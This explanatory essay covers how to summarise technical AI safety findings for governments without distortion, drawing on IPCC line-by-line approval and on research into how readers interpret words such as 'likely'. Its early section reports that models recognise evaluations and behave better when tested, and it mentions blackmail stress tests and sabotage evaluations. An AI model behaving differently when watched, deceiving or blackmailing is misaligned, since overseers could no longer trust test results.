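# Summarising technical AI safety findings for governments without distortion

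## What is a summary for policymakers, and what counts as distorting one?

A summary for policymakers is a short document that condenses a long scientific assessment for ministers and officials. The best-known examples come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC issues a summary with every report, and its *Preparing Reports* defines it as "a distillation of the main policy-relevant findings from the underlying report". The IPCC's member governments approve the text line by line, and De Pryck writes in *Governmental Approval* that this makes them active participants in the assessment.

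Artificial intelligence now has international assessments too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report*, part of a series mandated by the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July. Each opens with a three-page executive summary, which covers about 130 pages of text in the first report and about 35 in the second.

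Many officials will read only the three-page executive summary of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. Some have no choice, because the report's web page offers the summary in six languages but the full report only in English and French. An official who reads only Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish cannot check the summary against the full report.

### From a test to a minister's speech

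Many of the findings in these summaries come from evaluations, which test what an AI system can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) is a typical example. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute simulated scenarios in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company, to see whether it would sabotage safety research. They tested four models, one of them a pre-release snapshot. The findings apply to those models in that simulated job, and may differ for other models or jobs.

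A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare many models on one scale. SimpleQA Verified, for instance, uses short factual questions to measure how reliably a model recalls facts. Benchmarks yield single numbers, which are easy to quote. But Bengio and colleagues warn that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world, a problem they call the "evaluation gap".

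A system card is a developer's account of a new model and the tests the developer ran on it. The first people to condense the raw results therefore often have a product to sell. The contents list of Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes automated audits of the model's behaviour, a section on whether the model can tell that it is in a test, and outside testing by the UK institute and by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour.

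One finding from that card later appeared in a government speech. In 2025 testers noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised test scenarios as tests. According to the card, as quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation". Apollo Research could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025). The original concern was therefore that good test scores might overstate how well the model behaves.

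"Recognise" can also mean several things. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes what a model represents internally about being in a test from what it outwardly expresses or does about it, and notes that developers measure the phenomenon in different ways. In all six models studied, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could separate test prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Recognising a test need not change behaviour much. Anthropic reported in its card for a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, that the model showed far more spoken awareness of testing than before, but "only modest behavioral effects".

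The assessment report comes next in the chain. A team of more than 30 writers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio drafted it, and outside experts, government nominees, companies and civil society groups commented on it. In the section on "loss of control", meaning AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, Bengio and colleagues wrote that leading models were starting to reliably show awareness of being tested in experiments. They added that researchers had seen only rudimentary forms of the dangerous capabilities, in specific laboratory settings, and that current systems showed early signs of them "but not at levels that would enable loss of control".

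In the executive summary, the same team cut this to two sentences. They wrote in one that current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks, and in the other that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected.

The office of the report's chair then issued a press release, which PR Newswire carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). This version says that some models can distinguish the two contexts and "can alter their behaviour accordingly". It keeps the doubt about testing but omits the sentence about what current systems cannot do.

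The last link is *AI Safety Forum*, a speech that Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for technology, gave in Sydney in mid-2026. Charlton cited the report and told the audience that frontier models "are showing early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness". ("Situational awareness" is the report's term for a model's ability to use information about itself and its setting, including whether it is being tested.) Like the full section of the report, he used the words "early signs", but he omitted the half-sentence that follows them there. By this point, situational awareness had gone from being a reason to distrust test scores to being one item in a list of bad behaviours.

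Charlton was careful elsewhere in the speech. After describing a stress test in which a model chose blackmail in 96 per cent of trials, Charlton immediately added that this was a deliberately engineered simulation and that nobody had observed such behaviour in the real world. Charlton could also have warned that models may behave differently when they recognise a scenario as a test. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a passage in which Anthropic declined to report full results for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, from an expanded set of scenarios about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. Anthropic did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations because the model had shown many clear signs of recognising the scenarios as tests.

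### The working test

A usable standard is that a summary distorts a report if someone who reads only the summary would draw any conclusion that the report does not support. Leaving a minister too calm is as bad as leaving them too alarmed. Wording matters only through its effect on what readers infer, so a summary can rephrase everything without distorting the report, but it can also mislead readers with true sentences copied word for word.

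Leaving something out of a summary distorts the report only when the sentences that remain suggest something the full text does not. A three-page summary of a 130-page report has to leave out nearly everything, and the full reports are selective too. The UN panel states that it aims to cover only some of the most pressing opportunities and risks. Bengio and colleagues devote a box to two ways a model can acquire the wrong goal: its trainers may reward a poor proxy for what they want, or it may draw the wrong general lesson from good examples. Their executive summary omits the box, but an official who reads only the summary can miss this distinction without believing anything false.

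Distortions come in five main kinds. The sentences in this table are invented.

| Kind of distortion | Underlying report | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | With its safeguards off, the model completed six of ten simulated break-ins. | The model completes six of ten break-ins. |
| Certainty raised or lowered | Two small studies suggest that the filter may stop most dangerous requests. | The filter stops most dangerous requests. |
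| Selective omission | The model passed two safety tests and failed three. | The model passed safety tests on fraud and privacy. |
| Changed cause or responsibility | The developer cut testing short and missed the fault. | The complexity of the technology hid the fault. |
| Recommendation presented as a finding | Eight of twenty developers publish their test results. | The evidence shows that governments must make developers publish. |

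These kinds of distortion overlap. Charlton's "early signs" could be classed as a dropped condition or a selective omission, and the choice matters little. The change of cause deserves its own row because it can lead a government to the wrong remedy even when every fact about the danger is intact. A regulator will fund research if they think the cause is complexity, but write a rule about testing if they think it is a shortened test.

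The executive summary of the *International AI Safety Report* omits a condition given in the section on cyberattacks. In that section, Bengio and colleagues wrote that one AI system had found 77% of the vulnerabilities "introduced by the competition organisers". In the executive summary, they wrote that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software".

The competition was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Its organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs and scored automated systems on finding and repairing them. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), most of the planted flaws were hand-made imitations of historical bugs, used in case the originals were in the AI models' training data. The organisers could calculate a percentage because they knew how many flaws they had planted. No such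 percentage can be calculated for real software, because nobody knows how many flaws it contains. An official who read only the summary's sentence could reasonably conclude that AI finds three quarters of the flaws in the software a ministry runs, which nothing in the report supports.

The full section also contains errors. The ACTION AI Institute, a research institute with ties to one of the finalist teams, gives 77% as the collective score of all seven finalists, not the score of one system. DARPA also corrected its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), cutting the count of planted flaws from 70 to 63. The systems had found 54, so the share rises from 77% to 86%. A summary that followed the section exactly would have passed the working test and still misinformed its readers, because the test measures fidelity to the report, not the report's accuracy.

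The figure's meaning changed again in the trade press. ComplexDiscovery (2026) wrote that the 77% result had placed the agent in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams, but DARPA's final had seven teams, all running automated systems. The chair's press release mentions a top-5% placing in "a major cybersecurity competition" without naming it, so two contests seem to have been confused.

### Findings and recommendations

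The fifth kind of distortion depends on a rule that both international reports set themselves. The UN panel describes its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The phrase comes from the IPCC, and Lidskog and Sundqvist's *Political Context* calls it a self-imposed goal there. The UK Government's report of an IPCC workshop, *IPCC AR7 idea generation workshop*, distinguishes information that can help someone understand how to act from prescription, which is "telling someone what they should do". For example, if a minister is deciding whether to require filters, it is relevant that a filter stops nine in ten dangerous requests. Saying that the minister should require them is prescriptive, because the decision also depends on what filters cost and how much risk the country will accept. Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, explains that the UN panel makes no recommendations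 so that it can stay strictly evidence-based and keep its work out of politics.

A summary can easily slip from reporting findings into recommending policy, even after noting that the original report makes no recommendations. The Australian Department of Industry's page *International AI safety report 2026*, updated in June 2026, states that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. A few lines later, it reports the finding that AI progress to 2030 could slow, continue or accelerate, and adds that this "highlights a further need" for developers, researchers and policymakers to adopt risk management practices. There may be such a need, but three possible futures do not by themselves imply a course of action, and a hurried reader will attribute the advice to the scientists.

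The UN's own outlets did something similar with the UN panel's report. UNRIC, a UN information centre, subtitled its explainer *AI explained* "Why the world needs to act now". UN News (2026) presented the findings alongside a remark by the panel's co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, that the risks are already "too high". Ressa is entitled to that view, but it is a judgement about acceptable risk, which no measurement can settle. The IPCC has never entirely separated its findings from such judgements either. Lidskog and Sundqvist credit it with demonstrating that climate policy is necessary while withholding firm political advice.

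### The evidence dilemma

All of this would matter less if governments could wait for the science to settle. Both 2026 reports argue that they cannot, and both call the problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments may entrench ineffective or harmful measures if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

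The UN panel describes the problem differently. It says policymakers need evidence for their decisions, but by the time it exists "it might be too late to make them". This version states the danger of waiting and at most implies the danger of regulating too early. Charlton made the same point in Sydney, saying that the window to act may have closed by the time the evidence is undeniable. The UN panel was writing its own report, not summarising the other one, so this is not distortion under the working test. However, an official who reads only the shorter version gets an argument for acting now, while the longer version describes a choice between two risks.

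The dilemma also explains the timetable. Bengio's team drew on evidence published before December 2025 and released its report on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India that month. The UN panel published on 1 July, five days before governments met in Geneva for a first UN dialogue on AI governance, and promised further briefs on fast-moving issues. Officials get their summary while there is still little research. A claim about AI may rest on a single competition or on one company's tests of one model, whereas in an older science many studies support a claim, and a reader who misses one condition will probably see it again elsewhere. For example, the UN panel makes a conditional forecast, beginning with "if", that AI agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. The forecast extends a trend that the panel attributes to "one study".

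## What do governments change when they approve a climate summary line by line?

Governments have reviewed IPCC summaries for more than thirty years, and the record is unusually full. It includes successive drafts, thousands of written comments and published reports from the plenary sessions. The AI assessments are too new to show what governments do to a scientific summary over many rounds, so any AI body considering the same procedure can learn from the IPCC's record.

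People who know the process well disagree about it. In Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, Chris Field, a climate scientist who co-chaired the IPCC's working group on climate impacts, called the process "a little jewel". Some of those who wrote the 2014 report on cutting emissions complained that governments had turned a summary for policymakers into a summary by policymakers.

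### From outline to plenary

Governments get involved long before the final week. They decide whether the IPCC will write a report, and then approve an outline with chapter titles and bullet points. De Pryck, who observed IPCC plenaries between 2014 and 2022, describes delegates arguing over single terms even at this stage. Oil-producing countries, for example, have sometimes opposed the words "fossil fuel".

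The authors then write the chapters on their own, and governments comment on the second draft. Once the underlying report is complete, the IPCC sends governments a draft of the summary, called the government review draft. Governments comment in writing, and the authors revise the summary before the approval meeting.

Authors also try to anticipate objections. According to De Pryck, they check that they can defend each statement and that it does not cross a government's red line. This can lead them to censor themselves, though some keep a contested statement and argue for it in the plenary. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, co-written by a lead author of an IPCC health chapter, similarly says that authors may avoid clear statements because they have already had critical comments. Comparing drafts cannot detect this self-censorship if the statements were never written.

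The plenary usually takes a week. Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, facing a podium of authors, and the chair opens the summary one sentence or figure at a time. De Pryck sets out what happens next in a flowchart, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If no delegation comments, the sentence stands.
2. If delegations object, the authors explain the sentence or propose new wording.
3. If a few delegations are still unhappy, the chair sends them to a "huddle", an informal meeting at the back of the hall or in a corridor. If many are unhappy, the chair sets up a "contact group", a formal meeting in its own room. Two delegates run it, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and it can last for days.
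4. If the side meeting finds wording that everyone can accept, the sentence returns to the plenary for agreement.
5. If a few delegations still object, the IPCC can note their disagreement in the summary or in the report of the meeting. Governments usually prefer the meeting report, because they do not want the summary to name them.
6. If many still object, the plenary deletes the sentence or figure.

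Governments can remove a true finding from the summary much more easily than they can insert a false one. The summary must be consistent with the underlying report, and the IPCC would face severe criticism if it changed a statement without the authors' consent. These constraints do little to prevent omissions, because every remaining sentence can still be consistent with the report after a paragraph is removed, and authors cannot make governments agree to a paragraph they reject.

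Findings deleted from a summary normally remain in the underlying report, where an official can still find them if they know to look. In a factsheet, the IPCC (2018) distinguishes approval, the level of endorsement used for summaries, from adoption and acceptance. Governments "accept" the chapters without negotiating them line by line.

Approval commits a government to little. After the IPCC approved its 2018 summary on 1.5°C of warming, the United States had a statement included in the meeting report saying that approving the summary did not mean it endorsed all the findings.

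### Two ideas of consensus

Every sentence needs consensus, which De Pryck finds is understood in two ways. Under convergence, participants narrow the text down to the most robust conclusions, which nobody disputes. Under accommodation, they balance the text until it includes every party's concerns.

Convergence tends to shorten a summary and can remove a finding that is important but contested, while accommodation tends to lengthen it because each delegation gets a number, an example or a caveat.

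Accommodation worked well in a dispute in March 2023, when delegates met in Interlaken, Switzerland, to approve the summary of the IPCC's synthesis report. The report draws together everything the IPCC had published since 2015. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *58th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-58)* (2023) records an argument over a passage on historical carbon dioxide emissions. The draft focused on 1990 to 2019, which accounted for 42% of the total since 1850. India, supported by China, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Brazil and Mexico, wanted the passage to include the other 58%, which came before 1990. New Zealand, the United States and Australia stressed that emissions had accelerated in the later period.

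Both figures were correct, but readers could draw different conclusions from them about who is responsible, because the countries that industrialised first produced most of the early emissions. The authors confirmed that a slightly longer passage could include both, and the Panel agreed. The longer version was better because a reader who saw only the recent figure might have underrated the older emissions.

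Adding text to accommodate governments can also obscure a message. In another exchange at the same session, India and Norway warned that an extra sentence on temperature would overload a paragraph with numbers and dilute its point.

### Eight summaries before and after

The most thorough comparison of drafts is *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, *Science Advances*, 2016). It compares the government review draft with the approved text for all eight summaries from the fourth (2007) and fifth (2013–14) assessment cycles. Each cycle produced one summary on physical science, one on impacts, one on mitigation (ways to cut emissions) and one for the synthesis report.

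All eight summaries grew during approval, by between 17% (the 2007 impacts summary) and 53% (the 2007 mitigation summary). The average length rose from 5,572 to 7,270 words in the fourth cycle, and from 8,309 to 10,518 in the fifth. Governments therefore do not generally reduce summaries to a few bland sentences, but they could still weaken a text by adding to it, and word counts alone cannot rule that out.

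To find out why the text changed, Mach and colleagues went through one summary, on impacts (2014), revision by revision. They counted 886 changes, splitting a sentence into several if its parts had changed for different reasons. Authors made 598 before the plenary, and the other 288 came during it. The authors were responding to governments' written comments in the first stage, and the scientists leading the plenary introduced the new wording in the second, so these counts don't separate scientists' changes from governments'.

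The researchers assigned each change up to two purposes. The table shows each purpose as a share of all purposes assigned at that stage. The columns add up to less than 100% because the table leaves out two minor categories and some changes had only one purpose.

| Purpose of the change | Authors' revision | Plenary |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
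| Emphasis | 9% | 12% |
| Comprehensiveness | 8% | 15% |
| Typographical adjustment | 8% | 4% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |
| Degree of qualification | 5% | 6% |
| Balance | 3% | 5% |

Before the plenary, authors mostly made the text clearer and more rigorous. Changes in the plenary focused more on making the text relevant to policy and its sets of examples more complete. The plenary accounted for about a third of the changes but 46% of the added length. Governments approved three long tables of examples fairly quickly, perhaps because it is easy to add a row for a government that wants one.

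By the paper's counts, 89 of the 886 changes, or one in ten, altered the "degree of qualification", the category closest to raising or lowering certainty. In the plenary it was 34 of 288, nearly one in eight. The category's overall share is given as 5%, about half the share of changes affected, because most changes had two purposes. The percentages also do not separate changes that made a claim firmer from those that made it weaker. This matters in a summary where words such as "likely" have fixed meanings, and the 5% figure does not show that governments left certainty alone.

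Approval did not make the summaries unreadable, contrary to another common complaint. Four of the eight became easier to read on a standard measure based on word and sentence length, and in most the links between ideas became clearer. Mach and colleagues found them about as readable, on several measures, as professionally edited climate summaries from the World Bank and the US government, although the IPCC's summaries used more abstract wording and jargon.

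### What the fifth cycle cut

Mach and colleagues also tracked passages that were politically sensitive in the fifth cycle. The table gives word counts for six of them.

| Passage | Summary | Draft | Approved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The so-called "hiatus" in warming | Physical science | 54 | 128 |
| Cumulative emissions | Physical science | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic impacts | Impacts | 113 | 259 |
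| Box on Article 2 of the climate convention | Impacts | 445 | 593 |
| International cooperation | Mitigation | 677 | 233 |
| Box on Article 2 of the climate convention | Synthesis | 156 | 0 |

Most of these passages grew, some to more than double their length. When delegates can still agree on a sensitive subject, they seem to settle their differences by adding explanation, whereas the passages they cut were ones they could not agree on.

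Governments cut the most from the mitigation summary, which they approved in Berlin in April 2014. They shortened its section on international cooperation by two thirds and removed three whole figures and ten figure panels that showed emissions for countries grouped by region or income. De Pryck adds that governments fought over a paragraph on how effective the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions, had been. Several governments did not want the summary to include statements that could affect their position in the ongoing negotiations towards the Paris Agreement.

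It is harder to say whether these cuts distorted the summary, because Mach and colleagues did not test whether the remaining text misled readers about, for example, whose emissions were growing. But they accept that cuts on this scale may narrow a summary's conclusions and upset their balance, which could distort them.

Article 2 sets the climate convention's goal of preventing dangerous human interference with the climate, so a box about it bears directly on how much warming governments should tolerate. The impacts session approved its box after long discussion, but the synthesis session deleted its own. Both boxes covered Article 2, so the subject alone cannot explain the difference. Mach and colleagues point to how each session was run, especially the skill of its chairs. They may be right, but Field, who co-wrote the paper, co-chaired the working group whose box survived. The synthesis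 session was also seven months later, closer to the Paris talks.

Summaries seem to lose more words, relative to the number added, when the approval session is tense. For each summary, the researchers divided the number of words deleted by the number added. The ratio was 0.47 for the 2007 impacts summary and 0.33 for the 2014 mitigation summary, and observers had described both sessions as especially tense. It was no higher than 0.17 for the other six. Tension may have caused the deletions, but the researchers note that rewriting before the session could also have caused the tension, because authors may have changed so much that delegates arrived to find an unfamiliar text.

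Authors have some power in these disputes. John Broome, a philosopher who was a lead author, recalls that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the 2014 synthesis report. The authors threatened to resign. In a passage De Pryck quotes, Broome writes that "this made the delegates suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides reached agreement through go-betweens the next day. This is one participant's memory of one paragraph, but it is plausible because governments want a text that carries the scientists' authority, which they would lose if the scientists resigned. Authors would struggle to use the threat often, especially over minor changes in wording.

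### The 2023 synthesis summary

The Interlaken session ended two days late, after delegates had worked around the clock from Friday to Sunday evening. By Saturday night many delegates, including many from developing countries, had left because they could not change their travel plans. One delegate, close to tears, told the hall that "the inclusive process is not happening". Under the IPCC's procedure, a sentence passes when nobody in the room objects, so a delegation that has gone home cannot stop it. Small delegations therefore have the least influence over the sentences approved last.

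Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded the arguments paragraph by paragraph, and many of them helped the reader. Tanzania questioned a mention of aerosols, tiny particles that cool the climate, because policymakers might think they were a solution to global warming. China noticed that two temperature figures in different parts of the text did not match. The authors explained that one was for observed warming and the other for warming attributed to human activity, over slightly different periods.

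Other requests would have changed the message. Iran wanted to add natural causes of warming, but an author objected that their contribution was minimal. When Ecuador questioned the words "high confidence" in a sentence about rapid recent warming, the chair, Hoesung Lee, reminded delegates that the authors decide such qualifiers. The sentence passed after Saudi Arabia had "global warming" changed to "global surface temperature", the wording in the underlying report. Leaving qualifiers to the authors protects the part of a sentence that governments could most easily weaken without appearing to change the facts.

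The hardest dispute in this part of the text was over a bracketed phrase that named carbon dioxide and methane as the main greenhouse gases behind the warming. India, China, Brazil, Iran and Saudi Arabia wanted the names removed. New Zealand suggested saying carbon dioxide "followed by" methane, which Togo and Niger liked because it would help countries with limited resources set priorities. A huddle eventually deleted the phrase and put each gas's exact contribution in a new footnote. This made the summary more precise, but a minister who skips the footnotes will miss the ranking that Togo and Niger wanted.

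A line on fossil fuels seems to have disappeared. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* quotes the journalist Ajit Niranjan, who wrote that Finland tried to have fossil fuels named as the root cause of climate change and that Saudi Arabia resisted. The approved opening paragraph refers to "unsustainable energy use", along with land use, lifestyles and patterns of consumption, which is accurate but makes the main cause less clear. Niranjan's account reaches us second-hand, and the public record is incomplete where it would be most useful, because the Bulletin covers the plenary while much of the bargaining happens in huddles and contact groups.

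### Who asks for changes, and who gets them

Individual disputes make it easy to suspect oil producers. Bayer and Crippa (2025) tested this suspicion on the 2022 mitigation summary in their working paper *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*. They matched each of the 4,347 written comments that 42 governments sent on the review draft to one of 40 passages in the text.

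The main measure of dependence on carbon was a country's oil wealth per person. A Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, estimates how the number of comments rises with oil wealth. The model compares governments' comments on the same passage, so a long or technical passage that attracts comments from everyone does not skew the result. Other versions of the model account for national income, scientific output, the size of the delegation and whether English is an official language.

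Governments with more oil wealth commented more. An increase of one standard deviation in oil wealth was associated with about 1.2 extra comments per passage, against an average of just over four, and the link held when the researchers added the other factors. The model's predictions for individual countries are less reliable. Its simplest version predicts almost 13 comments per passage from Saudi Arabia, with a range of about 6 to 29. In a later paper, the same researchers count 202 Saudi comments in a somewhat smaller set, or about five per passage. The United States, France and the United Kingdom sent the most comments.

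Countries' comments also reflected interests other than oil. Countries with large industrial sectors were much more likely to comment on passages about carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide and buries it underground. Countries with large farming sectors or high beef consumption concentrated on passages about land use. Small island states, which face rising seas, also sent many comments.

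One sentence in the draft recommended carbon capture in industry "for remaining CO2", which implies that companies should cut their other emissions first. Norway, an oil producer, asked the authors to delete that phrase, while Saint Lucia, an island state, asked them to add a warning about the technology's drawbacks.

Bayer and Crippa do not claim that these comments succeeded in changing the text or that the motives were bad, since a government may simply know its own country better than the report's authors do. To find out whether comments succeeded, *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) used assistants to compare the draft with the revised text and judge what had happened to 3,646 comments. The report's authors had acted on 31% of the comments, on a generous definition, and 8% had led to a deletion. The report's authors rejected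 Norway's request.

Authors also seemed to favour comments from countries where they worked. The predicted chance of acceptance was 43% when none of the academics responsible for a passage worked in the country that sent the comment, and 63% when about a third of them did. Crippa and Bayer suspect that career incentives explain this, because governments influence appointments and research funding.

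But the researchers could not reproduce the effect in an experiment. They gave IPCC authors made-up comments and varied the country each was attributed to, and academics were no more likely to accept a comment from their own country. The sample was small, and authors answering alone in a survey may be more careful to look neutral. So far, the favouritism is a pattern found in one summary, and its cause is unproven.

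Governments' comments are often accepted simply because they improve the summary. The United States asked why a figure showed solar and wind power with similar capacity but different shares of the electricity supply. The authors rewrote the caption to explain that wind produces about twice as much electricity as solar from the same installed capacity. Crippa and Bayer treat the experts' draft as an approximation of pure science, and changes to it as signs of politics. By that standard, the new caption is a sign of politics, even though it leaves the reader better informed.

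### Which findings are at risk

The reassuring evidence has weak points. Mach and colleagues were insiders who say they chose the 2014 impacts summary because they knew it best. Their familiarity helped them work out why each change was made, but it also meant judging a process that Field had helped run. Mach assigned a purpose to each change and Freeman checked them, but a change coded as "clarity" might look like a retreat to an outsider. They coded only one summary, from a session that went fairly well. Nobody has done the same for that year's mitigation summary, where the worst cuts happened.

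Word counts miss edits that change a sentence's meaning but not its length. In 1995, IPCC authors and delegates from oil-exporting countries spent two days on one adjective. According to the climate scientist Michael Mann, whose account appears in *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports*, the draft described an "appreciable" human influence on the climate, and the approved text called it "discernible". The first word suggests that the influence is large, and the second only that scientists can detect it.

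A more basic problem with all of these comparisons is that they measure how much the approved summary differs from the draft, not how much it differs from the underlying report. A change can bring the summary closer to the report, as it did when delegates added the earlier emissions in 2023, or take it further away. To find out which is more common, someone would have to check approved sentences against the chapters and ask readers what they concluded from each.

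Even so, the evidence suggests fairly clearly that approval mostly makes findings about the physical climate, and lists of impacts and examples, longer and better explained. The findings at risk are those that a negotiator could use against a government in talks already under way: which countries emit most, how rich they are, whether a treaty has worked and how much warming is too much. Bayer and Crippa think governments refused to be grouped by wealth and past emissions because the groups could have become a precedent for deciding who must cut emissions or pay. Findings at risk are usually left out or made vague rather than misstated, so the damage is hard to see from the summary alone. An official who needs an answer to one of those questions should read the chapters of the full report.

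## Do words such as "likely" carry uncertainty to the reader?

The IPCC's authors choose qualifiers such as "high confidence", but these words help officials only if officials understand them as the authors intended. Experiments since 2009 suggest that most readers interpret them differently.

### Two scales

The IPCC uses calibrated language, a fixed vocabulary with stated meanings. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales, including a likelihood scale that describes how probable an outcome is.

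| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely".

The confidence scale describes how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". They have no formula for this, but confidence should rise with more evidence and more agreement. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading a confidence level as a probability.

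A coin toss shows the difference between likelihood and confidence. We can have very high confidence that heads is about as likely as not. Now suppose a new AI filter stopped eight of ten dangerous requests in its only trial. On that evidence, it will likely stop the next one. But this prediction deserves low confidence, because specialists disagree about whether the requests resembled those of real attackers, and a second trial could easily overturn it. An official who hears only "likely" would give the prediction the same weight as one based on fifty trials.

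The IPCC mostly avoids this combination. Its authors should have high or very high confidence before they assign a likelihood to an event, and they can then leave out the confidence level. This saves space, but a reader who does not know the convention cannot tell that "likely" on its own implies strong evidence. Under the guidance, authors should also not write "about as likely as not" when they do not know.

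### What readers take the words to mean

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por gave 223 volunteers from a US university community 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers moved a slider to the probability they thought the report's authors intended. Some saw only the words, some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each term.

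When the sentence contained no numbers, the volunteers' median estimate for "very likely" was 86%, just below the IPCC's minimum of 90%, and a quarter of them put it below 70%. Their median for "very unlikely" was 33%, although the IPCC means less than 10%. When the researchers printed ranges in the text, the medians moved to 90% and 17%, and the share of estimates outside the IPCC's range fell from 53% to 41%.

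The test sentences may have caused some of the confusion. To balance the terms, the researchers rewrote four sentences, which left three of them with double negatives. One said it was "very unlikely" that heatwaves "will not continue to become more frequent". However, the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

A much larger survey, described in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), confirmed the pattern. It covered 25 samples in 17 languages and collected almost 11,000 valid responses. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read eight IPCC sentences in different formats. Some saw the terms as the IPCC prints them, with a separate table of definitions. Others saw the range in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The table below shows how many of the participants' probability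 estimates fell within the IPCC's range.

| Term | Word alone | Word with range |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. A minister who reads the terms this way will be too calm about a harm that scientists call very likely and too alarmed about one they call very unlikely.

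Printing the range roughly doubled the share of correct readings for the two extreme terms. Even so, most people gave an estimate outside the printed range. Budescu told the journalists Verma, Howgego and Padma that some participants may have been unable to set aside their own views about the climate.

The overlapping ranges may also have confused people. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment with 924 people, using sentences from US intelligence reports and the US intelligence scale, whose ranges do not overlap. Readers' own ranges overlapped with the official ones by an average of 32% among those who saw only words and 66% among those who also saw the numbers in brackets. Neither a link to a table nor numbers that appeared when the reader hovered over the word helped much. Wintle and colleagues add that readers in the larger climate study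 opened the linked table only about one time in eight. Defining the terms in an annex is therefore not enough.

N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft the IPCC's 2014 summary on cutting emissions, told Verma and colleagues that policymakers from 195 countries understood the terms and had raised no serious objection. This is weak evidence, because people who misread a word usually don't realise it. His argument is stronger if officials who regularly read these summaries understand the terms better than the members of the public who volunteered for the experiments. But a minister reading an AI summary for the first time is probably more like those volunteers than like an experienced climate negotiator.

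Budescu also suggests changing the definitions to match how people ordinarily use the words. When his team rescored the Australian and British responses against such definitions, about 40% were consistent, compared with 26% under the IPCC's. Part of that gain arises because the IPCC's ranges for the extreme terms are narrow, and more responses fall within wider ranges. Wider ranges would also make it harder for authors who are 95% sure to say so in words. It seems better to keep the precise meaning and print the number, especially as the 2009 volunteers who saw narrower ranges gave narrower estimates.

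### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Scientists and officials often worry that giving a range will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with four online experiments on 4,249 people and a fifth experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531.

In the first experiment, people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group read, for example, that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of a range, a third group read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number was 4.52 with no uncertainty stated, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The difference between stating no uncertainty and giving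 the range was not statistically significant.

Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by a small amount, 0.15 standard deviations, and barely changed trust in the source. The verbal statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. Readers of a live article on the BBC site who saw unemployment given as "between 3.7% and 4.1%" recognised that the figure was uncertain, but trusted it and the statisticians as much as other readers did. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 figures and again found at most a slight loss of trust in the number and none in the source.

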